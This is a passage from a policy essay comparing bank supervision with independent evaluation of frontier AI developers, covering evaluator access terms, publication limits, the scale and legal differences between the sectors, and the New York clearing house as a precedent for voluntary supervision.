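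| What the public can read | Little, apart from formal orders | Reports, with redactions | Two reports, with possible redactions |
| Power to order changes | Yes, through the agency | No | No |

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Zvi Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. A bank would find it much harder to set such limits on its examiners, because obstructing an examination is a federal crime.

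AI evaluators have been more open than bank examiners, though. The public read about METR's disagreement with Anthropic within months, while Silicon Valley Bank's depositors learned of the examiners' 31 unresolved findings only after the bank had failed. Bank regulators keep such findings secret partly because publishing them could start a run, a danger that AI developers do not face in the same form.

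### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

AI developers resemble banks in the ways that make supervision worthwhile. Both can profit from risks that fall largely on other people, and both know far more about those risks than outsiders do. The savings institutions in Texas suggest how such firms may behave when they expect nobody to check. But the studies by Kandrac and Schlusche and by Hirtle and colleagues both studied examiners with legal power, so their results support giving AI companies supervisors with such power much more strongly than they support using evaluators who can only publish their findings.

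The United States has more than 4,000 banks, while only a few companies build frontier models. A government could therefore afford a resident team at every developer, and would not have to ration its attention as the Federal Reserve does. But an evaluator with five possible clients has more to lose from angering one of them, and a regulator has few firms to rotate its staff between. There will also be too few developers to find out which kind of supervision works by comparing hundreds of them.

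Bank examiners also know better than AI evaluators what to look for. Banks have been losing money on bad loans and rising interest rates for centuries, and an examiner can estimate such losses from a balance sheet. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that methods for evaluating AI are changing more slowly than the systems themselves. METR and Anthropic had access to much of the same evidence, and both were unsure how to interpret it. Examiners hesitated over a familiar risk at Silicon Valley Bank, and an official would probably find it even harder to halt a valuable model based on evidence that experts interpret in different ways.

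Mistakes may also be harder to repair with AI than with banks. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government guaranteed all of its deposits within days, but no amount of money can recall a dangerous open-weight model after its release. This is a reason to let AI supervisors act earlier than bank examiners would, and with less proof, though they would then sometimes stop a harmless model.

The last large difference is legal. A bank examiner can point to a rule that the bank has broken, and the bank can appeal. Hill argues that sending in supervisors does not work without standards that define what is forbidden, how much discretion they have and what follows from a serious finding. US federal law has no such standards for frontier models. The EU's AI Act comes closer, but it does not define the acceptable level of risk or put examiners inside companies.

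Supervision can begin before a law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to the New York clearing house, where banks settled payments with one another before the country had a central bank. The clearing house examined its members when rumours spread, published the results, and suspended or expelled banks that failed. The threat of removal was credible because a bank outside the clearing house would have had trouble doing business. AI developers don't belong to a similar body, so a company that broke a voluntary agreement could keep training and selling its models.
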